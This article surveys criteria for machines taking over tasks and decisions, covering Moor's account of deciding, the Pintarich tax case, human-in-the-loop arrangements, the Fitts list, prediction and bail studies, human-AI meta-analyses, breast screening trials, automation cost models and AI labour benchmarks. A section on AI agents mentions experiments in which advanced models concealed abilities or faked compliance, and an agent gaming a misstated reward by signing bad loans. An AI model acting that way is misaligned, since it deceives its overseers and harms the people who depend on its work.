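# Criteria for when machines take over tasks and decisions from humans

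## What it means for a machine to take over

Engineers, economists, lawyers and philosophers have proposed criteria for when a machine should do a task or make a decision in place of a person, and for when it will. The answers can differ. For example, a hospital may keep human readers for scans that software reads better, and an employer may let software sort job applications because it is cheap, even though it sorts them badly.

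Machines were taking over tasks and decisions from humans long before today's AI. Thermostats took over regulating heat, autopilots took over holding a course, and credit scores took over much of the judging of borrowers. Each did one narrow task. Newer AI systems work from instructions in ordinary language. According to *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how users delegate work to these systems, they extend the old questions about machines taking over to a wider and more open-ended range of tasks.

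### Tasks, decisions and delegation

A task is a piece of work whose result someone can describe in advance, such as reading a scan for signs of a tumour. A decision is a choice between courses of action, such as whether to operate. The two overlap. Software that reads a scan also chooses between "tumour" and "no tumour", and a loosely described task includes decisions. Someone who asks an assistant to find a decent hotel near the station leaves the assistant to choose the price, the street and what counts as "decent". AI systems often receive vague instructions like this, and *Babysitting AI Agents* connects the vagueness with the greater discretion these systems have over the work.

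Delegation means giving another agent, human or machine, the power to act or decide on one's behalf, usually within limits. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposal for controlling what AI systems may access, starts from contract law, where delegation is the transfer of contractual duties from one party to another. It then lists ways to limit delegation, such as requiring the delegate to keep to a stated condition or capping the number of times the power can be passed on.

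Writers disagree about whether responsibility is transferred along with authority. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) holds that good delegation transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, whether the delegate is a person or an AI system. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership from delegation. It gives the example of Alice, who owns a trading program and lets it trade up to $50,000 between two fixed times. The program's right to trade ends at the second time, but Alice remains its accountable owner throughout. This second approach is easier to apply to machines, because a firm cannot sue a program as it could a careless contractor.

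### Whether a machine can decide

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), the philosopher James Moor distinguishes two senses of "deciding" to answer the objection that machines cannot take over decisions because they only carry out steps while people do the deciding. In the narrow sense, to decide is to arrive at a selection by any means, as a person does when picking a card in a card trick. In the broad sense, deciding includes investigating possible courses of action, weighing them, and selecting one on that basis. The objection can then be stated more precisely as the claim that a computer can decide only in the narrow sense, as a coin toss can.

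Moor's counterexample was a program for playing checkers by A. L. Samuel, an early researcher in machine learning. Samuel reckoned that a complete search of the game would involve perhaps 10^40 choices of move, so the program could not calculate its way to a certain win. It looked a few moves ahead and gave each resulting position a score, using a polynomial whose terms stood for features of the board. In its simplest form such a score is

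score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

where each f is a feature (some configuration of pieces and squares) and each w is the weight that the program currently gives it. By playing many games, sometimes against itself, the program adjusted the weights and tried out other features from a stockpile. It began as a poor player and came to beat a human champion. Since it found the available moves, evaluated them and selected one on that basis, Moor took it for a plain case of deciding in the broad sense. That it used a polynomial did not count against it, because a person could choose moves by the same method, only much more slowly.

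A second objection is that deciding must be conscious. Moor replied that much human deciding is not. People choose food and clothes without knowing why, and a driver in heavy traffic can make complex decisions while thinking about something else. His reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because a critic can accept that a particular decision need not be conscious and still hold that only a being capable of consciousness can make decisions. For most practical purposes the dispute can stay open, because an applicant whom a bank refuses is in the same position whether or not anything conscious weighed the application.

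The third objection is that people make the decisions and merely use computers to do so. Moor responded by distinguishing the ability to make a decision, which is competence, from the power to make it, which requires the right position and authority. Many people may be able to make the decisions of a United States president, but only one person at a time has the power, which comes from an election under the Constitution. Voters use the president to make decisions, but the president is still a decision maker. People can likewise give decision-making power to a computer, and in Moor's words, "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control".

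Companies now apply much the same distinction to AI. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at ExxonMobil rate what a system can do separately from what the company authorises it to do. The first rating is the upper limit for the second, but the company can authorise less, just as a firm may require a fully competent employee to ask for approval.

An Australian tax case shows how far the law can differ from Moor's account of deciding. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $1.16 million, including about $335,000 in interest, and asked the office to waive the interest. An officer entered some details into a computer template, and the system generated a letter accepting a lump sum of $839,115.43 that was "inclusive of" interest. The officer did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich paid the lump sum. The office later said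 it would waive only a small part of the interest, and he argued that the letter had already settled the matter.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia ruled against Pintarich by two judges to one. The majority reasoned that making a decision generally involves both reaching a conclusion through a mental process and expressing it in an outward act, and that nobody at the tax office had reached a conclusion about the interest. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the expectation of a human mental process might soon be an artefact of the past and that the legal conception of a decision "cannot be static". Australia's High Court refused leave to appeal that October (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*).

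The case is weaker evidence against Moor than it may look, because the template weighed nothing and so, on his account too, made no decision in the broad sense. But the majority's test, applied strictly, would also exclude a program that did weigh a taxpayer's request, though the two judges accepted that their general statement might not fit every issue. Kerr mentioned that legislation can avoid this difficulty, as the Business Names Registration Act 2011 already does by providing for computer programs to make decisions that count as a government agency's. The power to make those decisions comes from the statute rather than from the program's ability, just as the president's power comes from an election.

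### Three events with one name

"Taking over" can mean that a machine becomes able to do the work, that someone assigns it the work, or that people lose the practical means to take the work back. The first two meanings correspond roughly to Moor's ability and power.

A machine may be able to do a job that nobody gives it, for reasons of cost, law or preference. An organisation may also give a machine a job that it does badly, or let a weak machine act on its own in a small matter. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats a system's independence as its designers' choice, because they can have a capable system stop at intervals to ask for feedback or let a less capable one run alone on simple, clearly limited work.

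The third event is harder to see, because a legal right to take work back can remain after the means of doing the work, such as trained people, usable records, time and money, are gone. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) treats full autonomy as a generally undesirable goal because the principal, the person or body for whom the system acts, loses control. Whether that loss is permanent depends on which of these means the principal has kept.

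### One loan, four arrangements

A bank that introduces software into its lending in stages shows how these things can be separated. At first the software only supplies data on the applicant's income, debts and repayment record. A clerk weighs the data and selects an outcome, so she decides in both of Moor's senses. She can change her mind until the bank signs the loan agreement, and her manager can overrule her. She answers to the manager, and the bank answers to the applicant. Even at this stage the software has some influence, because the clerk won't consider a debt that is missing from the screen.

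Next the software adds a recommendation to approve or refuse. If the clerk works through the file and treats the recommendation as a second opinion, she still decides in the broad sense. If she signs whatever the software recommends, the software weighs the case and she selects only in the narrow sense, like the person picking a card. The file looks the same in both cases. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, distinguishes between authority, which concerns the decisions a system may make, and autonomy, which concerns how independently those decisions go through in practice. The software has no authority over the loan, but it has a good deal of autonomy if the clerk signs everything. She can still reverse the outcome and must still answer for it, even though she may not have made the judgement herself.

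The bank then changes the default, so that the software's choice takes effect at the end of the day unless the clerk objects. Previously, no loan went out if she did nothing. The software now has the power to decide, and the clerk has an override, the power to stop or reverse a decision. How useful the override is depends on how much time she has for each application. If the bank gives her 400 applications in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each, so she can reverse any one decision but cannot examine them all. If a bad loan goes through, the manager who set her workload is at least as responsible as she is.

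In the last arrangement, no clerk sees the application. The software weighs the options, selects one and commits the bank's money, within a policy that people wrote. People can now reverse a decision only after it is made, and how well this works depends on the decision. A refused applicant can ask for a second look, but the house may have gone to another buyer by then, while an approved applicant already has a contract and the money. Tomašev and colleagues list reversibility among the task properties that matter for delegation, and ask for stricter safeguards where an act, such as a financial trade, is hard to undo. Zheng and colleagues trace failures under fully delegated authority to gaps in governance and accountability, which suggests that the managers who authorised the system should answer for its decisions. Moor wrote that "one cannot sue a computer", and although the software caused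 the refusal, it bears no legal or moral responsibility.

None of the four arrangements is by itself the third kind of taking over. A bank that lets software decide alone can return to human decisions next month if it still employs people who know how to judge a borrower. A bank that only takes recommendations from software, with a clerk signing every loan, may have no practical way to take the work back if, after ten years, no one left can assess an applicant without the score.

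### The loop, and AI agents

Engineers and officials say the clerk is in the loop if she must approve each action, on the loop if she can watch and stop actions, and out of the loop if she does neither. These are her positions in the last three arrangements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* notes that military guidance on weapons uses "in the loop" and "on the loop" to spell out what meaningful control would be. It also treats a machine's autonomy as relative to human control and as a matter of degree, which is why numbered scales exist. The loop terms describe a person's relation to single actions, so a director who can switch off the lending software is out of the loop for every loan but still controls whether the software runs.

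The terms are harder to apply to AI agents, which use tools to pursue a goal over many steps without an instruction for each one. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey, found no generally accepted definition of an agent. OpenAI describes agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user, while Anthropic emphasises that they direct their own processes and use of tools. If the bank told an agent to clear the backlog by Friday, it might query credit registers, write to applicants for missing payslips and send out offers. A clerk in the loop would have to approve every query and letter, which would remove much of the saving. A clerk on the loop would have to know when to step in, and the survey cites research in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over.

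Delegating to AI agents also raises what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which the delegate may pursue something other than what the principal wants. In AI systems this is called misalignment, and it can occur without any intent to deceive. Tomašev and colleagues think that most present agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although they cite experiments in which advanced models concealed abilities or faked compliance under controlled conditions. An imperfectly stated objective is enough to cause misalignment. If a bank wants loans repaid but rewards its agent for loans signed, a highly capable agent may sign many bad loans.

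Before the bank moves from one arrangement to the next, its managers need answers to four questions, and a good answer to one does not settle another. Tests of performance and reliability show whether the software judges borrowers as well as the clerk does, and keeps doing so. Tests of cost show whether the bank would spend less on the software, its supervision and its mistakes than on the clerk's wages. Rules for single cases and moral limits determine whether the software may decide a particular application, or any application, however good its record. Scales of autonomy and requirements of human oversight cover who can stop the software, and whether that person could do so in time.

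## Comparing machine and human performance

The oldest criterion for dividing work between people and machines is to give each task to whichever does it better. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors applied it to air traffic control, in a report for the United States National Research Council. They wanted to know which jobs in a future control system should go to human operators and which to machines, and they drew up 11 statements about what each did better.

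| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast to control signals and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly and then erasing it |
| Remembering a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
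| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Taken literally, the list implies that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. Its authors compared people only with "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what machines might later do. Their caution was justified, because computers now store far more than anyone can remember, and machine learning gives them a form of inductive reasoning, which no machine had in 1951.

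More recent comparisons have also become outdated. Bolander (2019), in *What do we loose when machines take the decisions?*, ranked chess as easiest for computers, driving as harder and small talk as hardest, and reversed the order for most people. He thought it conceivable that people would always use language better than computers. Within a few years, chatbots could make small talk fluently.

### Objections to Fitts's list

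In 1963, Nehemiah Jordan accepted the facts in every version of the list but objected to comparing people with machines at all. To make the comparison, a designer has to describe the person's work in terms that also fit a machine, and once that description is exact, an engineer can in principle build something that meets it. A designer who follows the list consistently therefore ends up designing people out of the system. Jordan thought that people and machines were complementary, because people are flexible but inconsistent while machines are consistent but inflexible.

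De Winter and Dodou (2011), the list's main defenders, reply to Jordan in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that nobody can describe mechanically some of the human abilities on the list, such as induction and judgement. Their reply holds only as long as nobody can describe those abilities that way. Fitts had seen this difficulty by 1962, when he wrote that failure to build a machine as good as a person at some function simply shows that we don't know how the person does it. He also called his attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

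Dekker and Woods (2002) raise an objection that would hold even if the list were accurate and up to date. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (the initials stand for "men are better at, machines are better at"), they argue that such lists treat automation as substitution, as if the machine did what the person used to do and nothing else changed. In their view, automation transforms people's work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines.

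Suppose a bank compares its clerks with software at reading loan files, finds the software better, and installs it. The clerks' job is now to spot the files that the software has misread, a different skill that the comparison did not measure. They may also get worse at it as they read fewer files themselves. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made a similar point about industrial plants, where automation can add to the problems with human operators, who remain responsible for abnormal conditions. Instead of asking which tasks should go to people and which to machines, Dekker and Woods would ask, "How do we make them get along together?"

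De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list, arguing that designers cannot use theories of complementarity to decide whether to automate a given function, and that these theories are hard to test. They treat the list as a scientific theory of how designers actually divide work between people and machines, and judge it by criteria such as simplicity, plausibility and fit with the evidence. The list does well on these criteria. In aviation, robotics and driving, designers have mostly automated routine work and left diagnosis and planning to people.

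They also point out that the 1951 report anticipated what many of its critics would say. It urged great caution in assuming that people could monitor a complex machine and take over when it broke down, and it warned that pilots who relied on the autopilot might become less skilled at manual control.

Fitts deserves credit for the warnings, but they appear in the report's text and not in the list. The case for the list as a theory is also weaker than it looks. De Winter and Dodou count cost as part of performance, along with precision, power and speed. With cost included, almost any decision to automate can be described as giving work to the better performer, which makes their theory nearly as hard to refute as its rivals. Even if the theory accurately describes what designers do, that is not a reason to do the same.

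Still, Dekker and Woods's question arises only after someone has decided to bring in a machine, and that decision requires a comparison. Given their objection, the bank should compare its clerks working as before with the clerks and software working together under the new routine, including the mistakes that the new routine introduces.

### Formulas and expert judgement

Fitts's list compares general abilities, but psychologists who study prediction have compared people and formulas on the same cases, which gives much firmer evidence. Paul Meehl began this research in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He asked how best to combine information about a person, such as test scores and personal history, to predict how a patient will respond to treatment or whether a prisoner will reoffend. In clinical prediction an expert combines the information mentally, while statistical (or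 mechanical) prediction uses a fixed rule that always gives the same answer for the same facts. Meehl reviewed some twenty studies and found that the rule did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald, Lebow and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared mechanical prediction with expert judgment. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, while the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equal.

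These results support using formulas instead of people to combine information, but they don't show that a formula can collect it. An interviewer may have to notice that a patient is agitated before a formula can give agitation a weight. The formulas' advantage likely came from consistency, because an expert may weigh the same fact differently from one day to the next. It did not come from anything like intelligence, since many of the formulas were very simple.

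Meehl also supplied the best-known objection. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data, so the observer should ignore the formula. Defenders of human judgement conclude that people should be free to overrule a formula in any exceptional case.

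Whether overruling the formula improves the results depends on how well people recognise exceptions. If the formula gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no forecasts right, someone who overrules it four times and is right in three cases raises the total to 92. Someone who overrules it 20 times and is right in six lowers the total to 82, because 14 correct forecasts have become wrong. Overruling helps only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the person picks. Overruling it because of a broken leg easily meets that condition, but overruling it because an applicant seems unusually honest may not. The objection therefore supports letting people overrule the machine for facts that are rare, plain and missing from its data, but gives little support to a general right to second-guess it.

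### Moor's test of competence

The studies of prediction could measure accuracy because the patient either recovered or did not, but much work has no such clear outcome. Moor's 1979 paper, which distinguished the ability to decide from the power to decide, also explained how to judge that ability. He thought that how well a computer does any intellectual task is an empirical question, and he named two kinds of evidence, the record of decisions and the justifications offered for them.

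Which kind matters more depends on the standards for the work. Standards are clear when each decision, or each series of decisions, is plainly correct or incorrect. Moor's example is betting on horses. If a bettor routinely picks winners, it hardly matters that he can't say how, and if he can't pick winners, his reasons are small consolation. One success is not enough, however. Samuel's checkers program had beaten a champion, but Moor wanted a substantial record against a variety of opponents before he would call its competence established. (How much testing is enough is a question of reliability, which has a section of its own.)

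Standards are fuzzy when people cannot easily classify some of the decisions as correct or incorrect, as with a professor's grades. Although nobody can count how many of the grades are incorrect, a colleague can ask the professor why an essay got a B and judge the answer.

MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for hospital patients with bacterial infections. It applied more than 200 rules, each with a set of conditions and a conclusion, and could show a doctor which rules had led to its advice. Experts sometimes disagreed about the right therapy, so its performance could never be judged conclusively. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. That figure supports using MYCIN to advise a doctor who checks its reasoning, but not to replace the doctor. Comparing MYCIN with doctors would also require a figure for how often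 experts accept other doctors' recommendations.

MYCIN's justifications were good evidence because the rules it displayed were the rules that had produced the advice. Neural networks learn from examples and have no such list of rules. Bolander describes how Instagram's image filter blocked a picture of Easter simnel cakes as nudity, and nobody could find out exactly why, because the classification came from the combined effect of millions of numerical weights. Newer systems can write a fluent justification for almost anything, but it may not describe how they reached their answer.

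Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, finds a useful precedent in American administrative law, which requires agencies to give their true reasons for a decision rather than plausible ones made up afterwards. Under a similar rule, Moor's test would count a justification in a machine's favour only if there were independent evidence that it reflects how the machine decided. Moor partly anticipated this by allowing examination of a program's internal workings as a third kind of evidence. He thought this examination was dispensable in principle where performance was good enough, but it is harder to do without when the performance being judged consists mostly of giving justifications.

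Moor was arguing against the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who held on moral grounds that machines should not act as judges even if they reached correct decisions. But Moor was equally wary of trusting computers too readily. He imagined a company announcing that a computer had decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer had only worked out which 20% of employees had the least seniority. Whenever someone cites a computer's decision, he thought, people should ask what the computer is competent at and "How has the competence been demonstrated?"

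### When outcomes are missing

A record of past decisions can mislead even where standards are clear, because in many decisions the choice determines whether anyone learns the outcome. A bank finds out whether the people it lent to repay, but never whether the people it refused would have. Betting on horses is different, because the race shows whether a horse wins regardless of who bet on it.

The best-known study of this problem, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec and colleagues, examines bail decisions from several years of arrests in New York City. In these decisions, judges choose whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The law there required judges to consider the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court, and the researchers trained an algorithm to predict that risk from past cases. But only released defendants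 can miss a court date, so the records contained no outcome for defendants whom judges had jailed.

Suppose that 100 defendants have identical records on paper. The judge sees them in court, releases the 60 who have relatives there to support them, and jails the other 40. Six of the 60 fail to appear, which is 10%. An algorithm trained on the paper records and the outcomes of the released defendants would estimate a 10% risk for all 100 and release them all. If 16 of the 40 jailed defendants would have failed to appear, the true rate for the whole group is 22%. The algorithm would appear to be more lenient than the judge at no extra risk because its data omit the family support that the judge saw in court.

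Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of the problem by using differences between judges. Cases were assigned to judges roughly at random, so lenient and strict judges faced similar defendants. The researchers started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known. They then had the algorithm select which of these defendants to jail until the release rate matched that of stricter judges. This let them compare the algorithm's additional jailings with those of the stricter judges without guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released.

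The algorithm made better choices than the judges. In the study's simulations of a full policy, it could cut failures to appear by up to about 25% without changing the number of people jailed, or cut jailing by up to about 42% without increasing failures to appear. Caputo cites the study as evidence that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges.

The evidence for the algorithm's predictions is strong, but the evidence for replacing judges with it is weaker. The larger figures depend on simulating a policy that no court ran. Judges may also have had aims other than the one the algorithm predicted, such as preventing violence or sparing a defendant's job, and a judge who is worse at predicting missed court dates may be better at achieving those aims. If courts gave judges the algorithm's score as advice, the result would depend on which scores the judges ignored. The study supports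 a trial of the algorithm as an adviser, with a record of every case in which the judge departs from its advice.

### People and AI together

Advice of this kind is the usual compromise between human and machine decisions, and many people assume that it combines the strengths of both. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this assumption in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Many had several conditions, which gave 370 results in all.

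To compare accuracy in one experiment with error rates or quality in another, they converted each result into a standard unit, Hedges' g:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / S

M₁ is the average performance of people working with AI, and M₂ is the average performance of whatever they are compared with. S is the pooled standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread around the average), and J is a correction for small samples, slightly below 1. A g of 0.5 means that people working with AI did better than the comparison by half a standard deviation.

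Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). So AI usually helped people, but on the measured task an organisation would have done better on average by using only the stronger of the two. They call a gain over people alone augmentation and a gain over the stronger of the two synergy, which was absent on average.

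People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI to begin with (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination performed worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments used the same research design for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate in each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and people with the AI scored 69%, less than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81% and people with the AI scored 90%, more than either alone.

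In over 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, the person saw the AI's output and made the final choice, so the result depended on knowing when to trust the AI. If the person's and the AI's errors were independent, at least one of the two would be right on about 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the bird pictures, and someone who always knew which to believe would reach those figures. The people classifying birds came close, while those judging hotel reviews fell 19 points short. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the machine is wrong. Elsewhere, people ignored the AI when it was right or relied on it too much, a tendency called automation bias that matters most for human oversight.

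The type of task also mattered. Decisions between fixed options showed a loss (g = −0.27). Creative tasks, such as writing or making images, showed a gain (g = 0.19), but this gain was based on only 34 results and could have been due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

These experiments mostly predate the spread of generative AI, which produces text and images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative systems only and found much the same pattern. Across 420 papers and 1,955 results, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. Results were also better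 where people and AI handled different parts of the task, an approach that only three experiments in the earlier analysis had tried.

The newer figures warrant some caution because AI agents found and read the papers and extracted the numbers. The three researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, and they warn that the agents may have missed studies or misread statistics. They also can't say whether dividing the work caused the better results, because the experiments that divided it may have differed in other ways.

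Both analyses set a slightly harsh standard for combinations, because they compare each one with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, and a manager has to choose before seeing the results. Results also varied widely between experiments, so the average can't settle what a particular hospital or bank should do. It does undermine the common argument that keeping a person in charge of the final choice must improve accuracy. Where an AI is clearly better at a decision task, the evidence on performance favours letting it decide alone or giving the person a separate part of the work. Keeping the person's final say would then need another justification, such as law or safety. Where people are better, the evidence favours giving them an AI assistant.

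### Screening and diagnosis

Medicine has some of the best evidence from real work. In Denmark, the company Corti built software that listens to emergency calls and warns the call-taker when it detects signs of cardiac arrest. It misses some cases and raises false alarms in others. According to Bolander, more cardiac arrests were detected overall with the software, but a few more ambulances were sent out. This supports using the software to assist call-takers but is little evidence about replacing them, since the comparison was between call-takers with and without the software, and call-takers also have to find the address and calm the caller.

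The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read those with lower scores and two read those with the highest, with the software marking suspicious areas. This cut radiologists' readings by about 44%.

Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in 2026. Their main measure was interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include some that the earlier screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to test whether the new method was no worse, and the results showed that it was not. Screening with the software caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without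 it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who did not have cancer.

The researchers followed the women whom screening had cleared, so they could count missed cancers. The New York bail records had no comparable outcomes for jailed defendants. The trial supports replacing the second radiologist for most mammograms, but not removing the first, because a radiologist read every mammogram in both groups.

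Some direct comparisons between AI and doctors have found much larger gaps in performance. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025), a Microsoft study, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The doctor or the AI began with a short description of the patient, asked questions, ordered tests, and gave a diagnosis when ready. Microsoft's system, which had a language model play several coordinated roles, was right in about 80% of cases, while 21 practising doctors averaged 20%.

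The doctors were at a disadvantage because they worked without colleagues, reference books or search engines, and most were generalists facing cases that a hospital would send to a specialist. The journal had published the cases because they were unusual, and none of the patients was healthy, so the study could not measure how often the system would diagnose a rare disease in someone who only had a cold. The study also came from the company that built the system. The result is a good reason to test such a system as an adviser on puzzling cases, with real patients and with doctors who have their usual resources, but it is not a sufficient reason to replace a doctor.

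Even a fair comparison of performance would not always show whether a person or a machine should do the work. Moor rejected the rule that computers should never make decisions that people make more competently. He argued that some factory work and long space voyages are so boring or dangerous that it would be morally better to use a computer and accept somewhat worse decisions.

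## When replacing a person is worth the cost

An employer may keep a person on a task that a machine does better, because the savings would be too small to pay for the machine. Economists therefore use cost as a separate criterion to predict whether employers will automate a task, without judging whether they should.

### The cost condition

In task-based economics, producing anything involves many tasks, and a firm gives each task to workers or to machines, whichever is cheaper. Joseph Zeira published an early model of this kind in 1998, and Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, added the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage. In its simplest form, the condition is that a firm automates a task when

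r / m < w / h

Here r is the machine's hourly cost and m is the number of units it produces per hour, while w and h are the same figures for a worker. The units must be of the same quality. A machine that works at half a person's speed still meets the condition if it costs less than half as much per hour.

Most machines also have a set-up cost, F, which the firm pays once however much it produces. If the firm expects to produce Q units before it has to replace the machine, the condition becomes

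F / Q + r / m < w / h

Suppose a bank pays a clerk $40 an hour, and the clerk assesses eight loan applications an hour, at $5 each. Software would cost $200,000 to install and adapt, then $1 per application to run. It would save $4 per application, so the bank would break even at 50,000 applications. A large bank that expects 200,000 would pay $2 for each. A small bank that expects only 20,000 would pay $11 for each and would do better to keep its clerks, even though the software would judge borrowers as well there as at the large bank.

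If a supplier adapts the software once and sells it to 20 small banks, it spreads the set-up cost over 400,000 applications, and each application costs $1.50 before the supplier's profit. The break-even point also depends on wages. Where a clerk costs $12 an hour, the software saves only 50 cents per application, and a bank needs 400,000 applications to break even. The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) accordingly rates tasks country by country, and counts a task as exposed to automation only if available technology can do a substantial share of it well enough, reliably enough and cost-effectively.

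Automation can also weaken the case for further automation by lowering wages, because replacing a lower-paid worker saves less money. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that automation may reduce wages in a version of their model with a fixed stock of machines.

### Estimates for computer vision

Many earlier studies counted a task as exposed if a machine could technically do it. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li, Fleming and colleagues (2024) also considered cost for tasks that could be done by computer vision, software that interprets images. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a system would have to be to replace a worker, estimated the cost of building and running such a system, and compared that cost with the wages firms paid for the task. At the time, the tasks worth automating accounted for only 23% of the wages paid for exposed vision tasks.

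Svanberg and colleagues gave the example of a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year and spending about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A camera system that took over the checking would save at most about $14,000 a year, less than the system would cost. The researchers estimated that even if costs halved every year, machines would not be cheaper than people for half of the vision tasks until 2026.

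Several of the same researchers have since published a more detailed model. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a firm chooses how accurate a system to buy, instead of only whether to automate. Each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, because it takes disproportionately more data and computing power. If raising accuracy from 90% to 95% costs a firm $20,000 and saves $50,000 of labour, but going from 95% to 99% costs $300,000 and saves only another $40,000, the firm should stop at 95% and have people handle what the system can't. The paper applies the model to 420 vision tasks, using a survey of 3,778 experts to set the accuracy that each task requires.

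The newer study found that individual firms would gain from automating exposed vision tasks that account for about 11% of the pay for all such tasks, mostly through partial automation. The 2024 study put the share at 23%. AI has become cheaper since then, but the two studies model the firm's choice differently, so comparing their figures doesn't show that automation became less worthwhile or how falling prices affected it. In the newer model, cheaper AI makes more tasks worth automating, and the share rises sharply when one supplier serves every firm that performs the same task.

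Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation will often be the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their results for shared systems weaken this conclusion. Firms that adopt such a system typically automate the large majority of the task, which counts as partial automation in the model but is close to replacement for the workers. A firm that starts with a general-purpose model may also find it accurate enough without further training, which would remove most of the set-up cost that protected the bakers.

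### Paid work that AI can complete

General-purpose models have made it possible to test AI on a wide range of paid work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects for the *Remote Labor Index*, such as architectural plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. Each came with the client's brief, the files needed and a professional's finished work. The projects had taken a median of 11.5 hours, and their cost had a median of $200 and an average of $632.60. Three evaluators judged by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's.

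The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in 2025. Some failures were crude, such as an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the rise may come from better software around the models and larger budgets. Newer models have appeared since, so the best current system would probably score higher.

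The index also applies the cost condition directly, through a measure called autoflation, the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of the whole set of projects:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest acceptable cost of each project) / (sum of the human costs)

If an AI fails a project, the formula treats the AI's cost as infinite and so uses the human price. Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700 when people do them, and an AI can complete only the first, for $10. The total falls from $1,000 to $910, so autoflation is 9%, although the AI completed a third of the projects. In practice, the leading agent of 2025 completed 2.5% of the projects but only about 1.2% of the work by value. Autoflation is too optimistic as a forecast of savings, because it leaves out the money spent on failed attempts and assumes that the buyer knows which results are acceptable.

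OpenAI's GDPval test uses shorter and more precisely described tasks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, drawing on their own work in 44 occupations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). For 220 of these tasks, other professionals compared AI and human results without being told which was which. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. In updated results, the top model did so in about 74%.

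The newest GDPval scores rank AI models against each other. They come from GDPval-AA, a version used by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis. By October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 points, but the next two models were within the margin of error. The points are Elo ratings, as in chess, so a lead means only that one model's work would usually beat another's. The ratings don't measure how often either model's work would beat a person's.

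*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes how another AI model judged the work in the first version of GDPval-AA. This calls for some caution. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge on the Remote Labor Index, the judge ranked the models well but passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%.

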